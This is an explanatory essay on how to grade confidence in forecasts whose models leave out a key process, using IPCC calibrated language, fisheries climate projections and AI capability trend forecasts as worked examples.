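# Confidence labels for forecasts whose model leaves out a key process, in fisheries and AI

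## Confidence labels, probability terms and missing processes

Scientific assessments use short grades for their conclusions, such as "medium confidence" or "very likely". The best-known grading system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. A grade is fairly easy to assign when measurements settle the matter, but much harder when the conclusion comes from a model that leaves out something that could change the answer, and nobody can run an experiment large enough to find out.

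Projections of fish under climate change have this difficulty. Researchers feed simulated ocean temperatures, currents and plankton growth from Earth system models into an ensemble of marine ecosystem models (a set of models or model runs whose results they compare or pool). In the ensemble's projections, global fish biomass, the total weight of living fish, falls as the water warms, though *Global and regional marine ecosystem model climate change projections reveal key uncertainties* describes the regional projections as much more uncertain. Suppose that every model gives a species the same heat tolerance in 2100 as today. A species that breeds at two years old will pass through more than thirty generations by then, and natural selection may favour the individuals that cope best with warm water. The decline could then be smaller than in any of the projections. The same doubt applies to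 catch potential, a model's estimate of the largest catch that a stock or region could sustain.

A forecast of AI progress can have a similar gap. A forecaster plots the time horizon of successive AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the forecaster extends it. The line depends only on the calendar date, so it has no term for research feedback, the process by which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Stronger feedback would bend the line upwards.

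Evolution in the fish models and research feedback in the AI trend are both missing processes, because they affect the real outcome but the models leave them out.

### The IPCC's two scales

The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the grades. According to *Uncertainty*, O'Reilly's (2022) short history of the IPCC's calibrated language, writers of both the Fifth and the Sixth Assessment Reports worked from this note. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC had not revised the framework since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that its scales were hard to tell apart.

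A finding is the exact statement to which authors attach a label. They judge it on two dimensions, evidence and agreement. Evidence covers theory, understanding of mechanisms, data, model results and expert judgement. Authors weigh its type, amount, quality and consistency, then rate it as limited, medium or robust. Agreement is how far the sources concur, rated as low, medium or high. Together, the two scales form a grid of nine cells.

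| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | High agreement, limited evidence | High agreement, medium evidence | High agreement, robust evidence |
| **Medium agreement** | Medium agreement, limited evidence | Medium agreement, medium evidence | Medium agreement, robust evidence |
| **Low agreement** | Low agreement, limited evidence | Low agreement, medium evidence | Low agreement, robust evidence |

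Confidence increases towards the top right corner of the grid of evidence and agreement. It has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. A confidence label is a qualitative grade of how well evidence and agreement support a finding. No formula converts a cell into a level, and Mastrandrea and colleagues accept that the same cell can receive different levels. For some cells, notably low agreement with limited evidence, they advise authors to report the grid terms without a level. They also want authors to reserve "low" and "very low" for areas of major concern and to explain why they include such findings. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact.

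According to the note, evidence is generally most robust when there are multiple, consistent and independent lines of it. Independence matters a good deal when models leave out a process. Ten fish models with fixed heat tolerance may be independent in how they treat growth or predation, but they provide at most one line of evidence, and arguably none, on whether evolution will lessen the decline.

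The other scale deals in probabilities. A likelihood term is a word that stands for a probability range.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome | Status in the 2010 note |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Main scale |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Additional |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Main scale |
| Likely | 66–100% | Main scale |
| More likely than not | >50–100% | Additional |
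| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Main scale |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Main scale |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Main scale |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Additional |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Main scale |

The ranges overlap, and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. "Likely" extends to 100%, so a very likely outcome is also likely, and calling one outcome likely implies that all the alternatives together are unlikely. The probability may come from statistics, model runs or expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probability judgements from specialists. "About as likely as not" means that somebody has judged the probability to be between a third and two thirds. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using it to express a lack of knowledge, so an author who has no idea whether evolution will offset half of a fish decline cannot use it.

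Authors sometimes use both scales in one sentence. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment does this for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The very likely range is 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. The probability term covers the whole range, while the confidence labels show that its upper end has weaker support. A probability term without a confidence label implies high or very high confidence.

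Two further items in the note are relevant to models that leave out a process. Authors should publish a traceable account, which explains the evidence and judgement behind a label and includes any conditional assumptions. They should also grade causes and effects separately where one finding depends on another. This allows conditional findings, which hold only if a stated assumption holds. For example, "fish biomass will decline if heat tolerance does not evolve" may deserve much more confidence than "fish biomass will decline by this amount".

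### Why confidence lost its numbers

Confidence once had a numerical meaning. The IPCC (2005) guidance for the Fourth Assessment defined very high confidence as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, high as about 8 in 10, medium as about 5 in 10, low as about 2 in 10 and very low as less than 1 in 10. The guidance also had a likelihood scale much like the present one, so authors had two sets of probabilities. Confidence applied to the correctness of a model, an analysis or a statement, and likelihood applied to the occurrence of a well-defined outcome.

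That distinction was hard to maintain in practice, partly because of missing processes. Suppose model runs make an outcome very likely, but the authors doubt that the models include every relevant process. They could lower "very likely" to "likely", which includes the doubt in the probability, or keep "very likely" and add "medium confidence" to express the doubt separately. Both practices appeared in the Fourth Assessment, and readers could not always tell which one had produced a given term. The three working groups also used different scales. The physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the impacts group mixed likelihood and confidence, and the mitigation group used only evidence and agreement.

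The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and recommended against using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. For example, "Water stress will increase in the region" gives no date or emissions scenario, so it is bound to come true under some set of circumstances, and giving it an 8 in 10 chance of being correct adds almost no information. The revised guidance kept the scale's five words but dropped the numbers. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the qualitative scale prevents readers from interpreting confidence levels as subjective probabilities.

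"Medium confidence" therefore does not mean 50%, although readers who learned the older scale may interpret it that way. The change also made the labels harder to check against outcomes. Over many forecasts, readers can check whether events given an 8 in 10 chance happen about eight times in ten, but "high confidence" on its own no longer specifies a frequency to compare with the results.

### Four types of uncertainty in a projection

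A confidence label for a model projection has to account for several ways the projection can go wrong. *Uncertainties in projecting climate-change impacts in marine ecosystems* (Payne, Barange and colleagues, 2016) divides the uncertainty into four types, using a scheme borrowed from climate modelling.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers inside a model, such as growth rates or the share of a prey species in a predator's diet. Some of these numbers cannot be measured because they have no direct biological counterpart. Modellers often respond with a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the inputs and watch the output. For example, one team varied the input parameters of a food-web model of the northern South China Sea by up to 50%. A sensitivity analysis shows which parameters matter and how far the output can move, but not which output is most likely.

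Initial-condition uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge of a system's starting state, and small differences in that state can grow. Climate modellers ran one model 40 times under a single emissions scenario, with slightly different starting states for the atmosphere. In parts of North America, the projected winter temperature trend for 2005 to 2060 differed in sign between runs. Payne and colleagues knew of no climate projection for marine life that had explicitly treated initial-condition uncertainty.

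Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide people will emit, how hard they will fish, and how they will react to the forecasts. Modellers usually handle it by running the same model under several stated futures, without assigning probabilities to them.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which processes and equations a model should contain. Three models of where Atlantic mackerel can live, built from the same input data, gave similar results for the North Sea but substantially different results for the waters around Iceland. A comparison of models for Baltic cod produced an even wider range of outcomes, from extinction to unprecedented abundance. Both comparisons weighted the models equally, so they give a range of outcomes but no way to tell which is most probable.

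The main type of uncertainty changes over the course of a projection. For temperatures over the British Isles, initial conditions dominate in the first years and the choice of scenario generally dominates towards the end. Marine scientists had no comparable breakdown for fish when Payne and colleagues wrote.

A missing process normally counts as structural uncertainty, which in the IPCC's 2005 guidance includes significant processes that modellers have specified wrongly or have not considered. The 2005 and 2010 notes both warn that experts tend to underestimate this type of uncertainty, which is a reason to distrust a label whose traceable account covers only parameters and scenarios. A missing process can sometimes be treated as an uncertain parameter instead, but only if somebody knows it is missing. For example, one model of Baltic sprat left out cod, although cod eat sprat and future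 cod numbers matter greatly, and the modellers tried different rates of natural mortality instead.

### Three kinds of missing process

How much an author can do about an omitted process depends on whether modellers know about it and leave it out, they suspect it but understand it poorly, or nobody has thought of it yet.

The modellers knew about cod predation but left it out of the sprat model. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment similarly left out rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets, although it noted the exclusion, as O'Reilly recounts. A careful reader could at least work out the direction of the error, since faster ice flow raises sea level. O'Reilly adds that levees for the middle of the projected range are very different from levees for its upper end. Modellers leave out known processes for reasons such as computing time, lack of data or the model's original purpose. They can often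 estimate the effect separately and report it beside the projection.

Evolutionary adaptation in fish is one of the processes that are suspected but poorly understood. Biologists know that selection occurs and can name the mechanism the model leaves out, but they lack a good estimate of how fast heat tolerance would change in a wild, fished population, or of what the fish would lose in exchange. Research feedback in AI is similar. AI systems plainly contribute to AI research, but it is much less clear how large their effect on overall progress is and how it will change as the systems improve. An author can say which way such a process would probably push the outcome and can sometimes put rough bounds on the effect.

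If nobody has thought of a process, forecasters cannot predict the direction of the error it will cause or put a limit on its size. They can only judge the risk indirectly, from how often similar earlier projections met with surprises and how large those surprises were.

Payne and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" more broadly than this, for processes that become important in future and that models omit or represent badly. Their example is the adaptation of organisms to ocean acidification. But biologists can name and study that process, so it is not unknown in the same sense as one nobody has thought of. The broad usage makes it too easy to treat such an omission as bad luck, when an author could have named the process in the finding and said something about its likely effect.

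### Processes that are untested and processes that are untestable

The reason a missing process is untested also matters. Some are untested because nobody has done the work yet. A laboratory could keep a small, fast-breeding fish in warm tanks for ten generations and measure whether its heat tolerance rises. A software company could randomly assign tasks to engineers with and without AI help and time the results. Experiments like these give evidence about a mechanism, and if they are feasible and cheap but nobody has run them, that is a good reason to keep confidence low until somebody does.

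Neither experiment reaches the scale of the finding, though. No tank reproduces the ocean's predators, fishing fleets and shifting currents, and there is no second ocean without evolution to use as a comparison. Similarly, no one can rerun the last few years of AI research without AI assistants to see how much slower it would have gone. Waiting is a test of a sort, but a government that sets fishing policy now cannot wait until 2100, and even then the observed biomass would reflect adaptation together with everything else that had changed. Calling for more research is a sensible response to an untested process. If the process can't be tested at the relevant scale, more research can narrow the doubt but some will remain, and the confidence label has to allow for that.

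In place of an experiment, modellers usually run a hindcast, in which they simulate a past period and compare the results with observations. Payne and colleagues caution that good past performance does not guarantee good future performance, because climate projections almost always extrapolate. The problem is worse when a model leaves out a process such as evolution. If the ocean warmed only a little during the test period, evolution would have had little effect, and models with and without it would do equally well in the hindcast.

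### What a model's error bars can include

It may seem that a projection with wide error bars has already made allowance for whatever the model lacks. It has not, and a line of algebra shows why. Write the real outcome *y* as

*y* = *f*(*θ*, *x*₀, *s*) + *δ*

where *f* is the model, *θ* its parameters at their best settings, *x*₀ the starting state and *s* the scenario. The last quantity, *δ*, is the discrepancy term: what one must add to the model's output to represent the difference between the model at its best settings and the real system. Modellers produce error bars by running *f* many times with different parameters, starting states and perhaps scenarios. In every one of those runs *δ* is zero.

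Suppose, for illustration, that fish biomass falls by 5% for each degree of warming, give or take one percentage point. For three degrees of warming, the model gives a decline of 15%, with an error bar from 12% to 18%. If evolution offsets a fraction *g* of the loss, the decline becomes 5% × 3 × (1 − *g*). When *g* is 0.4, the decline is 9%. Varying the sensitivity over its full range gives declines from 7.2% to 10.8%, all outside the original error bar. More runs of the original model would not correct this, because none of them varies *g*.

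Adding more models helps only if some of them contain the process. When every model in an ensemble sets *g* to zero, the spread between them reflects their other differences, and the models can agree closely while sharing a large error. This is one reason the number of models that predict an outcome does not give its probability. TU Delft's *How to quantify uncertainty?*, a page from a course on expert judgement, reproduces a rule from a 2019 assessment that the frequency of an outcome within an ensemble does not in itself give the assessed probability.

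A trend line is a slightly different case. Any help that AI systems gave AI researchers in the past has already affected the plotted points, so the fitted slope includes some research feedback. But the line cannot represent that feedback growing stronger or weaker. Its error bars measure how far past points scattered around a steady trend, so they don't account for a change in the trend itself.

Payne and colleagues conclude that a formal assessment of the known uncertainties gives a lower bound on the true uncertainty, which is difficult and perhaps impossible to quantify. This seems right but incomplete. In the invented example, the omission moved the centre of the projection as well as casting doubt on its width, so stretching the bar equally in both directions would have put much of the extra range on the wrong side.

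People have to judge from outside a model how much to allow for the processes it leaves out. For example, under a middling emissions pathway in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, the climate models gave a 5–95% range of 1.1°C to 2.6°C for global warming in the last two decades of this century, relative to 1986–2005. On the models' own terms, that leaves a one in ten chance of an outcome outside the range. The IPCC's authors nevertheless called the range only "likely", meaning a two in three chance that warming will fall within it. A restatement from the London School of Economics treats the difference as roughly a one in four chance that the temperature will fall outside the range because of something unknown or unmodelled. That allowance came from the authors' judgement of the models, since no model run could have supplied it.

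## State the claim and check whether the omission matters

How much a missing process matters depends on the claim. A model that assumes fixed heat tolerance may reliably predict whether the total amount of fish in a sea will rise or fall by 2100, even if it predicts the tonnage poorly. An author therefore has to state the claim precisely before asking whether an omission could overturn it.

### Splitting one projection into findings

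"Climate change will reduce fish stocks" and "AI systems will soon handle much longer tasks" each combine several claims, which an author can separate by direction, size, date and place.

| Part of the claim | Fisheries | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Fish biomass in the region will be lower in the 2090s than in the 1990s. | The time horizon on software tasks will be longer in 2030 than in 2026. |
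| Size | It will be at least 10% lower. | It will be at least 16 times longer. |
| Date | The 10% decline will arrive before 2060. | The sixteenfold increase will arrive by mid-2029. |
| Place or setting | Biomass will fall in coastal waters as well as offshore. | The increase will hold for a company's own software as well as for test tasks. |

The findings need separate labels because some are harder to support than others. A decline of at least 10% is also a decline, so confidence in the size can never be higher than confidence in the direction. Mastrandrea and colleagues give instructions for each level of precision. If authors know the direction of a change but not its size, they should grade the direction where they can and explain why they do not expect the opposite. If they can give an order of magnitude, they should state the assumptions behind it, and grade those assumptions too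 when the result is sensitive to them. If the processes behind a variable are poorly known, they should assign no confidence level. If such a variable could rise or fall, they should describe what would cause each.

Each region needs a separate finding because a result for the whole ocean may not hold in a particular sea. *Global and Regional Marine Ecosystem Models Reveal Key Uncertainties* (Eddy, Heneghan and colleagues, 2025) compared global fish models with models that local specialists had built for the same waters. With an older generation of climate simulations, the global models projected a decline in 12 of 14 cases and the regional models in 7. With a newer generation, the counts were 12 of 12 and 8 of 12. In one simulation of Cook Strait in New Zealand, the global models projected a 5% decline and the regional model a 44% increase. According to the conference abstract *Uncertainty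 in future projections of global and regional marine fisheries catches*, projected catch decreases in the tropics and increases in the Arctic deserve higher confidence than changes elsewhere, a difference that a single label for world fisheries would hide.

### Separating "if the process is negligible, then X" from "X"

A model that leaves out a process supports a conditional finding: if the process is negligible, then X. Readers usually want to know whether X will happen. When the author can put probabilities on both parts, the relation between them is

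P(X) = P(X | N) × P(N) + P(X | not N) × (1 − P(N))

where N means that the process is negligible. Suppose that X has a 90% chance if the process is negligible, and that the process has a 60% chance of being negligible. The first term is then 0.54. The model provides no information about P(X | not N), which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of X lies somewhere between 54% and 94%. A conditional finding that is "very likely" supports an unconditional one that is only "more likely than not". Confidence labels do not multiply like this, but the same caution applies to them.

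"Negligible" also needs a number, such as "changes biomass by less than one percentage point". Without one, the conditional finding is nearly circular, because "negligible" could mean any effect too small to make the model wrong.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) make a similar separation in *Timelines Forecast*, which forecasts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption of supplies. Lifland's median was 2027 in a model that extends the time-horizon trend and 2028 in a more detailed model. After adjusting for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics, Lifland gave 2030. Readers can see from the three dates how much of the final answer comes from judgement, but the adjusted forecast lacks what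 the IPCC calls a traceable account of how that judgement was made. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objects that the adjusted forecast comes with no further explanation.

### Listing what the model leaves out

To find the omissions, an author can follow the causal chain from the driver to the outcome and mark each link as represented, held constant or absent. The author then needs to estimate the direction, largest plausible size and speed of each gap's effect. The table does this for an invented model of fish biomass in one sea, but leaves out the sizes.

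| Link in the chain | Treatment in the model | Effect of the gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions warm the water | Represented | None | – |
| Warmth slows growth and breeding | Represented, with fixed heat tolerance | Evolution would make the decline smaller | Several generations |
| Fish move to deeper, cooler water | Represented, with ample prey at the new depth | Scarce prey would make the decline larger | Years |
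| Species arrive from warmer seas | Absent | New arrivals would make the decline smaller | Years to decades |
| Fishing fleets respond | Fishing effort held constant | Either sign | Months to years |

The sign is often the easiest entry to fill in. *Groundfish biodiversity change in northeastern Pacific waters under projected warming and deoxygenation* covers species that live near the seabed. The paper could not quantify the uncertainty from evolution and changing relations between species, but it could still state that any adaptation would mean it had overestimated the change in areas where it projected losses. It also assumed that fish moving to new depths would find enough prey there. If they would not, the projected gains at those depths are probably too large.

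A process can be ruled out for an early forecast date if it acts too slowly to matter by then. A fish that breeds at two years old has only about five generations in a decade, which gives selection little time to act. A change in fishing rules, by contrast, can alter catches in the next season.

The size of the omitted process's effect is harder to estimate. The author should choose a bound generous enough that a specialist who thinks the process is important would accept it. If nobody can defend a bound, the finding has to stay conditional.

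For an AI trend line, the chain runs from money and staff to computing power and experiments, then to better algorithms and more capable systems, which in turn help run more experiments. A line fitted to dates doesn't represent any of these links separately, so the author has to ask whether each one will contribute more or less than it did during the period the data cover.

It is risky to take the list of omissions from the uncertainty section of the original study, because modellers tend to report the uncertainties that are easy to calculate. Planque, Bellier and Loots (2011), in *Uncertainties in projecting spatial distributions of marine populations*, surveyed 75 papers, published between 2005 and early 2010, with models that could project where marine species will live. They counted how many papers dealt with each source of uncertainty:

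| Source of uncertainty | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Values of the model's parameters | 69% |
| Choice of numerical method | 24% |
| Errors and gaps in the observations | 7% |
| Adaptation of the species, discussed | 4% |
| Choice of conceptual model | 3% |
| Adaptation of the species, included in the model | 0% |

A conceptual model is an idea about what controls where a species lives. The survey's text mentions only one paper that considered uncertainty about which conceptual model to use, which would be nearer 1% than 3%, but either figure is tiny. Of the papers surveyed, 95% included environmental conditions such as temperature as a control, and 7% included relations between species. Planque and colleagues suggest that parameters get the most attention because the usual statistical methods already produce confidence intervals for them.

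The survey measures attention, not importance, so it cannot show whether including adaptation would have changed any of the 75 results. Its authors also believed that practice was already improving. It is still a useful checklist of possible controls: environmental conditions, relations between species, attachment to a particular place, crowding, the influence of neighbouring areas, the age structure of the population and the persistence of past distributions.

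### Testing whether an omission changes a finding

Once the author has estimated the direction and largest plausible size of an omitted effect, they can add it to the projection and see which findings still hold. Suppose a model projects that biomass will fall by 15% in a northern sea and 3% in a southern one. The model leaves out species arriving from warmer water, which could add 0 to 10 percentage points to the projected change in either sea.

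| | Northern sea | Southern sea |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled change | −15% | −3% |
| Change with the new arrivals | −15% to −5% | −3% to +7% |
| "Biomass will fall" | Holds throughout | Fails once the gain reaches 3 points |
| "Biomass will fall by at least 10%" | Fails if the gain exceeds 5 points | False even without new arrivals |

In the northern sea, the omission does not change whether biomass is forecast to rise or fall, but it can overturn the finding about the size of the change. In the southern sea, it can reverse the direction, so "biomass will fall" can be stated there only as a conditional finding.

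An author who cannot agree with colleagues on the largest plausible size for the missing process's effect can instead calculate the smallest effect that would overturn the finding, then ask whether anyone considers it plausible. Specialists often find this question easier to answer. For the direction of change in the northern sea, the smallest such effect is 15 points.

The form of an omitted process's effect can matter as much as its size. New arrivals add biomass whether or not the resident fish decline, so they could turn the forecast decline in the southern sea into an increase. Evolution of heat tolerance is more likely to cancel only part of the loss, which would still leave a decline.

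Two omitted processes that could each contribute 10 points could together reverse the northern decline, even though neither could alone. The model's ordinary error also reduces the margin. After the largest gain from new arrivals, the northern sea still shows a decline of at least 1% if the error is 4 points either way, but it might show no decline if the error is 6 points.

### The same omission at short and long range

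The effect of an omission can grow the further ahead an AI forecast looks. Suppose the time horizon is now 8 hours and has been doubling every 6 months. Four more doublings would take 2 years and bring it to 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. Twelve would take 6 years and bring it to about 16 working years.

Now suppose that research feedback makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on. The time for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series,

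*T* = 6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

which gives 20.6 months for 4 doublings and 43.1 months for 12. The omission costs the short forecast about 3 months and the long one about 29. Other rates of change give the following times:

| Each doubling compared with the last | 4 doublings | 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 27.8 months | 128.3 months |
| The same | 24 months | 72 months |
| 5% shorter | 22.3 months | 55.2 months |
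| 10% shorter | 20.6 months | 43.1 months |
| 15% shorter | 19.1 months | 34.3 months |

"The time horizon will be 16 times longer within 30 months" is true in every row, so a forecaster could defend it without settling how strong research feedback is. "The time horizon will be 4,096 times longer within four years" is true only in the last two rows, because it requires each doubling to be about 8% shorter than the last. The confidence label on that second claim therefore depends on how confident the forecaster is in the 8% figure.

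The 10% figure comes from a real forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, who used it differently. They applied it to the possibility that long tasks become easier to extend, because a system that can handle a month of work may need few new skills to handle two months. They modelled AI's effect on research separately. They also gave a 10% chance to the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer.

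The formula needs care at long range. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total time approaches 6 / 0.1, or 60 months, so the time horizon would become infinite after five years, wherever it started. titotal derived this property for the original forecast and pointed out that its curve would predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029 even from a starting time horizon of one nanosecond. titotal also criticised the forecasters for treating the 10% as exactly known, and Lifland later gave it a range. A bounding test that uses such a curve should therefore vary the rate and stop well before the limit. In the invented example, the twelfth doubling already takes less than two months, which is hard to defend without evidence about how AI systems would produce it.

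Changing how a model treats research feedback has substantially shifted at least one published forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years from its April 2025 forecast. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how AI automates AI research.

### What a breakdown of uncertainty cannot show

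Some studies divide the total uncertainty in a projection among its sources, but using the result to decide which omissions matter can mislead. Cheung, Frölicher and colleagues (2016), in *Building confidence in projections of the responses of living marine resources*, divided the uncertainty this way for the catch potential of sablefish, a deep-water species, in the Gulf of Alaska from 2000 to 2060. They ran three versions of one fish model and compared a low-emissions scenario with a high one. To capture natural variability in the ocean, they used 20 runs of a single Earth system model with different starting conditions.

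Natural variability was the largest source of uncertainty in 2060, followed by differences between versions of the fish model. The choice of emissions scenario contributed less than 10% of the uncertainty. This is useful to a manager planning sablefish quotas because it suggests that even a firm commitment on emissions would do little to narrow the forecast before 2060.

However, the shares depend on what the comparison included. Differences between models had a much smaller share for sablefish than for sea surface temperature in the same region. Cheung and colleagues suggest this may be because the three versions of the fish model resemble one another more closely than the 15 climate models used for the temperature figures do. A more varied set of fish models could have produced a different ranking.

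A process absent from every model has no share of the total spread. Suppose three sources produce spreads of 5, 4 and 1 percentage points. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. If an omitted process would add a spread of 10 points, the true shares are 25%, 20% and 5%, and the omitted process accounts for the other 50%. The original shares also add up to 100%, so they don't show that anything is missing.

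The sablefish model's omissions include changes in fishing effort and the large swings in how many young fish survive to join the population. As a result, its projections varied far less from year to year than reported catches did, although the 20-year average of reported catches stayed within the projected range. The omissions are serious for a finding about next year's catch and probably less so for one about the trend over several decades.

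Because researchers cannot remove a process from the real ocean, they can use simulated fish to test how omitting it changes the shares of uncertainty. In *Recommendations for quantifying and reducing uncertainty in climate projections of species distributions*, Brodie, Smith and colleagues (2022) simulated three species off the US West Coast, one of which resembled sablefish. They fitted statistical models to simulated data for 1985 to 2010 and compared the projections up to 2100 with the known truth. When they gave the models only temperature and withheld the other drivers, differences between the statistical models accounted for a much larger share of the uncertainty. Because the breakdown attributed the effect of the missing drivers to the choice of model, a reader might have concluded that the remedy was a better statistical method.

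The sablefish-like species also shows that a model can fit past data well and still leave out a key process. Almost all the models fitted the historical period well. By 2100, only 4% of the conditions this species faced were outside the range of the historical data, compared with 28% for a tuna-like species, yet projections for the sablefish-like species deteriorated more. Brodie and colleagues think the likely reason is that they had given the simulated population 20-year swings in the survival of young fish, and the statistical models could not represent those swings.

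For processes that nobody can yet model well, Cheung and colleagues propose running an extra scenario that assumes high levels of biological and social adaptation. Comparing it with the standard run would show how large the effect is under that stated assumption. An author could then compare the size of the effect with the margin in each finding.

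## Weigh the evidence when the process cannot be tested

An author needs evidence about a missing process to bound its effect. When researchers cannot run an experiment at the scale of the finding, they use hindcasts, natural analogues, experiments on parts of the system, theory and expert judgement instead. Many also cite agreement among models. Researchers can use Bayes' rule to weigh all of these on a common scale.

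### Agreement among models with the same omission

Let L be the hypothesis that the missing process has a large effect, and N the hypothesis that its effect is negligible. For any piece of evidence E,

P(L | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | L) / P(E | N)] × [P(L) / P(N)]

The last bracket is the odds before considering the evidence. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the process were large than if it were negligible. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds by 4, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

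Suppose ten fish models all project a decline of at least 10%, and none of them lets heat tolerance evolve. Their equations and inputs, and therefore their projections, would be the same whether real fish evolve quickly or hardly at all. Their agreement is equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An author who began with odds of 1 to 3 that evolution matters should keep those odds, even after a hundred such models.

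There are two exceptions. Modellers sometimes leave a process out because somebody measured it and found it small. That measurement is evidence, but the author should cite it directly and count it once, not ten times. Modellers may also have tuned their models to past observations that the process affected, so the fitted numbers partly reflect it. If they left the process out for lack of data or computing time, the omission is not evidence about its size.

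Agreement among models still supports the conditional finding. When models that treat growth, predation and movement differently all project the same decline, it is less likely to be an artefact of one treatment. Suppose evolution has a 60% chance of being negligible, and agreement raises the probability of the decline in that case from 70% to 95%. The overall probability of the decline then rises from somewhere between 42% and 82% to somewhere between 57% and 97%. The range is still 40 points wide, and more models of the same kind can't narrow it, because its width is the chance that evolution is not negligible.

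### What hindcasts and natural analogues can show

A hindcast can test for evolution only if the past warming was large enough for the effect to show. In the earlier example, fish biomass falls by 5% per degree of warming, or by 3% with evolution. After half a degree, the predicted declines are 2.5% and 1.5%. If surveys measure the change with a normally distributed error whose standard error is 5 percentage points, an observed decline of exactly 2.5% favours the version without evolution by a factor of only 1.02. After three degrees, the predicted declines are 15% and 9%, and an observed decline of 15% would favour the version without evolution by a factor of about 2, so the test becomes useful only once most of the warming has happened.

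A model's failures can be better evidence about a missing process than its successes. If models that assume fixed heat tolerance had repeatedly overestimated past losses, evolution could explain the error, but so could a fall in fishing that the modellers had missed.

A natural analogue is a place or period that already has the projected conditions. *Impacts of ocean warming on fish size reductions*, for example, concerns fish on the world's hottest coral reefs. Analogues have an advantage over most experiments because populations in warm places have had many generations to evolve. But a stock that must adapt by 2100 may have far fewer generations, so an analogue is better used as an upper bound on adaptation than as a best estimate. Warm and cold waters also differ in food, predators and fishing, any of which could explain differences between their fish.

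### What partial experiments, theory and experts can show

An experiment on part of a system can isolate a cause, which neither a hindcast nor an analogue does well, but its result is hard to scale up to the whole system. In *Projecting the future state of marine ecosystems, "la grande illusion"?*, Planque (2015) points out that food, currents, parasites and other species can override a temperature effect measured in a tank. Planque cites a review by Cahill and others of populations that went extinct under warming, in which changed relations between species mattered more than the direct effect of heat on organisms. Trials that time programmers with and without AI help are similarly limited because writing code is only one stage of AI research.

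Theory is most useful where data are lacking. *Conservation physiology of marine fishes*, a review of how physiology can inform policy, describes a causal mechanism as a prerequisite for confident projections of where species will move. A statistical association between fish and their habitat does not supply that mechanism. But a mechanism can be plausible, match the data and still be wrong. If two mechanisms predict an observation equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the observation does not favor either one, however striking it is.

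Expert judgement can combine all of this, and for some processes there is little other evidence. But specialists read the same papers and have often built the models in question, so ten who agree may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent opinions. Averaging their answers can also hide disagreement. If half the experts give a process a 90% chance of being important and half give it 10%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Formal elicitation reduces some of these problems, but it can't supply evidence that the experts lack.

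### The projection that fish will shrink

One long dispute in fisheries science involves every one of these substitutes. It began with a projection by Cheung, Sarmiento and colleagues (2012), in *Shrinking of fishes exacerbates impacts of global ocean changes on marine ecosystems*, which appeared in print in *Nature Climate Change* in 2013. It starts from a standard equation for the growth of a fish of weight *W*:

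d*W*/d*t* = *HWᵃ* − *kW*

The first term is the rate at which the fish builds tissue, which Cheung and colleagues assume its oxygen supply limits. The second is the rate at which its tissue breaks down. They set *a* at 0.7, so a fish that doubles in weight can build tissue only about 1.6 times as fast but loses it twice as fast. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at a maximum weight of

*W*∞ = (*H*/*k*)^(1/(1 − *a*))

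According to *The gill-oxygen limitation theory (GOLT) and its critics* (Pauly, 2021), the exponent is below 1 because gills are two-dimensional surfaces that cannot keep up with the oxygen needs of a growing three-dimensional body. In the model, warming speeds up breakdown more than building, and a fall in dissolved oxygen slows building. Both reduce *H*/*k*, and the equation magnifies the reduction. When *a* is 0.7, the exponent on *H*/*k* is 3.33, so a 5% fall in the ratio cuts maximum weight by 16%.

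Cheung and colleagues applied the equation to 610 species of exploited fish that live near the seabed, under a high-emissions scenario. Two Earth system models supplied the ocean conditions, and one fish model calculated growth, population changes and movement. In the simulations, the average maximum weight of the fish in a given place fell between 2000 and 2050 by 14% in the Pacific, 20% in the Atlantic and 24% in the Indian Ocean. About half of the decline came from individual fish growing less. Their maximum weight fell in more than three quarters of the populations, with a median reduction of 10%. The rest came from fish moving towards the poles at roughly 27 to 36 kilometres per decade, which brought smaller species into waters where larger ones had lived.

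The headline figure was a decline of 14–24%. This range describes differences between places, not how wrong the model might be, because its two ends match the figures for the Pacific and the Indian Ocean. UBC's press release, *Fish getting smaller as the oceans warm*, reported that the maximum weight fish can reach could fall by 14–20%, but the paper's median decline for individual fish was 10%.

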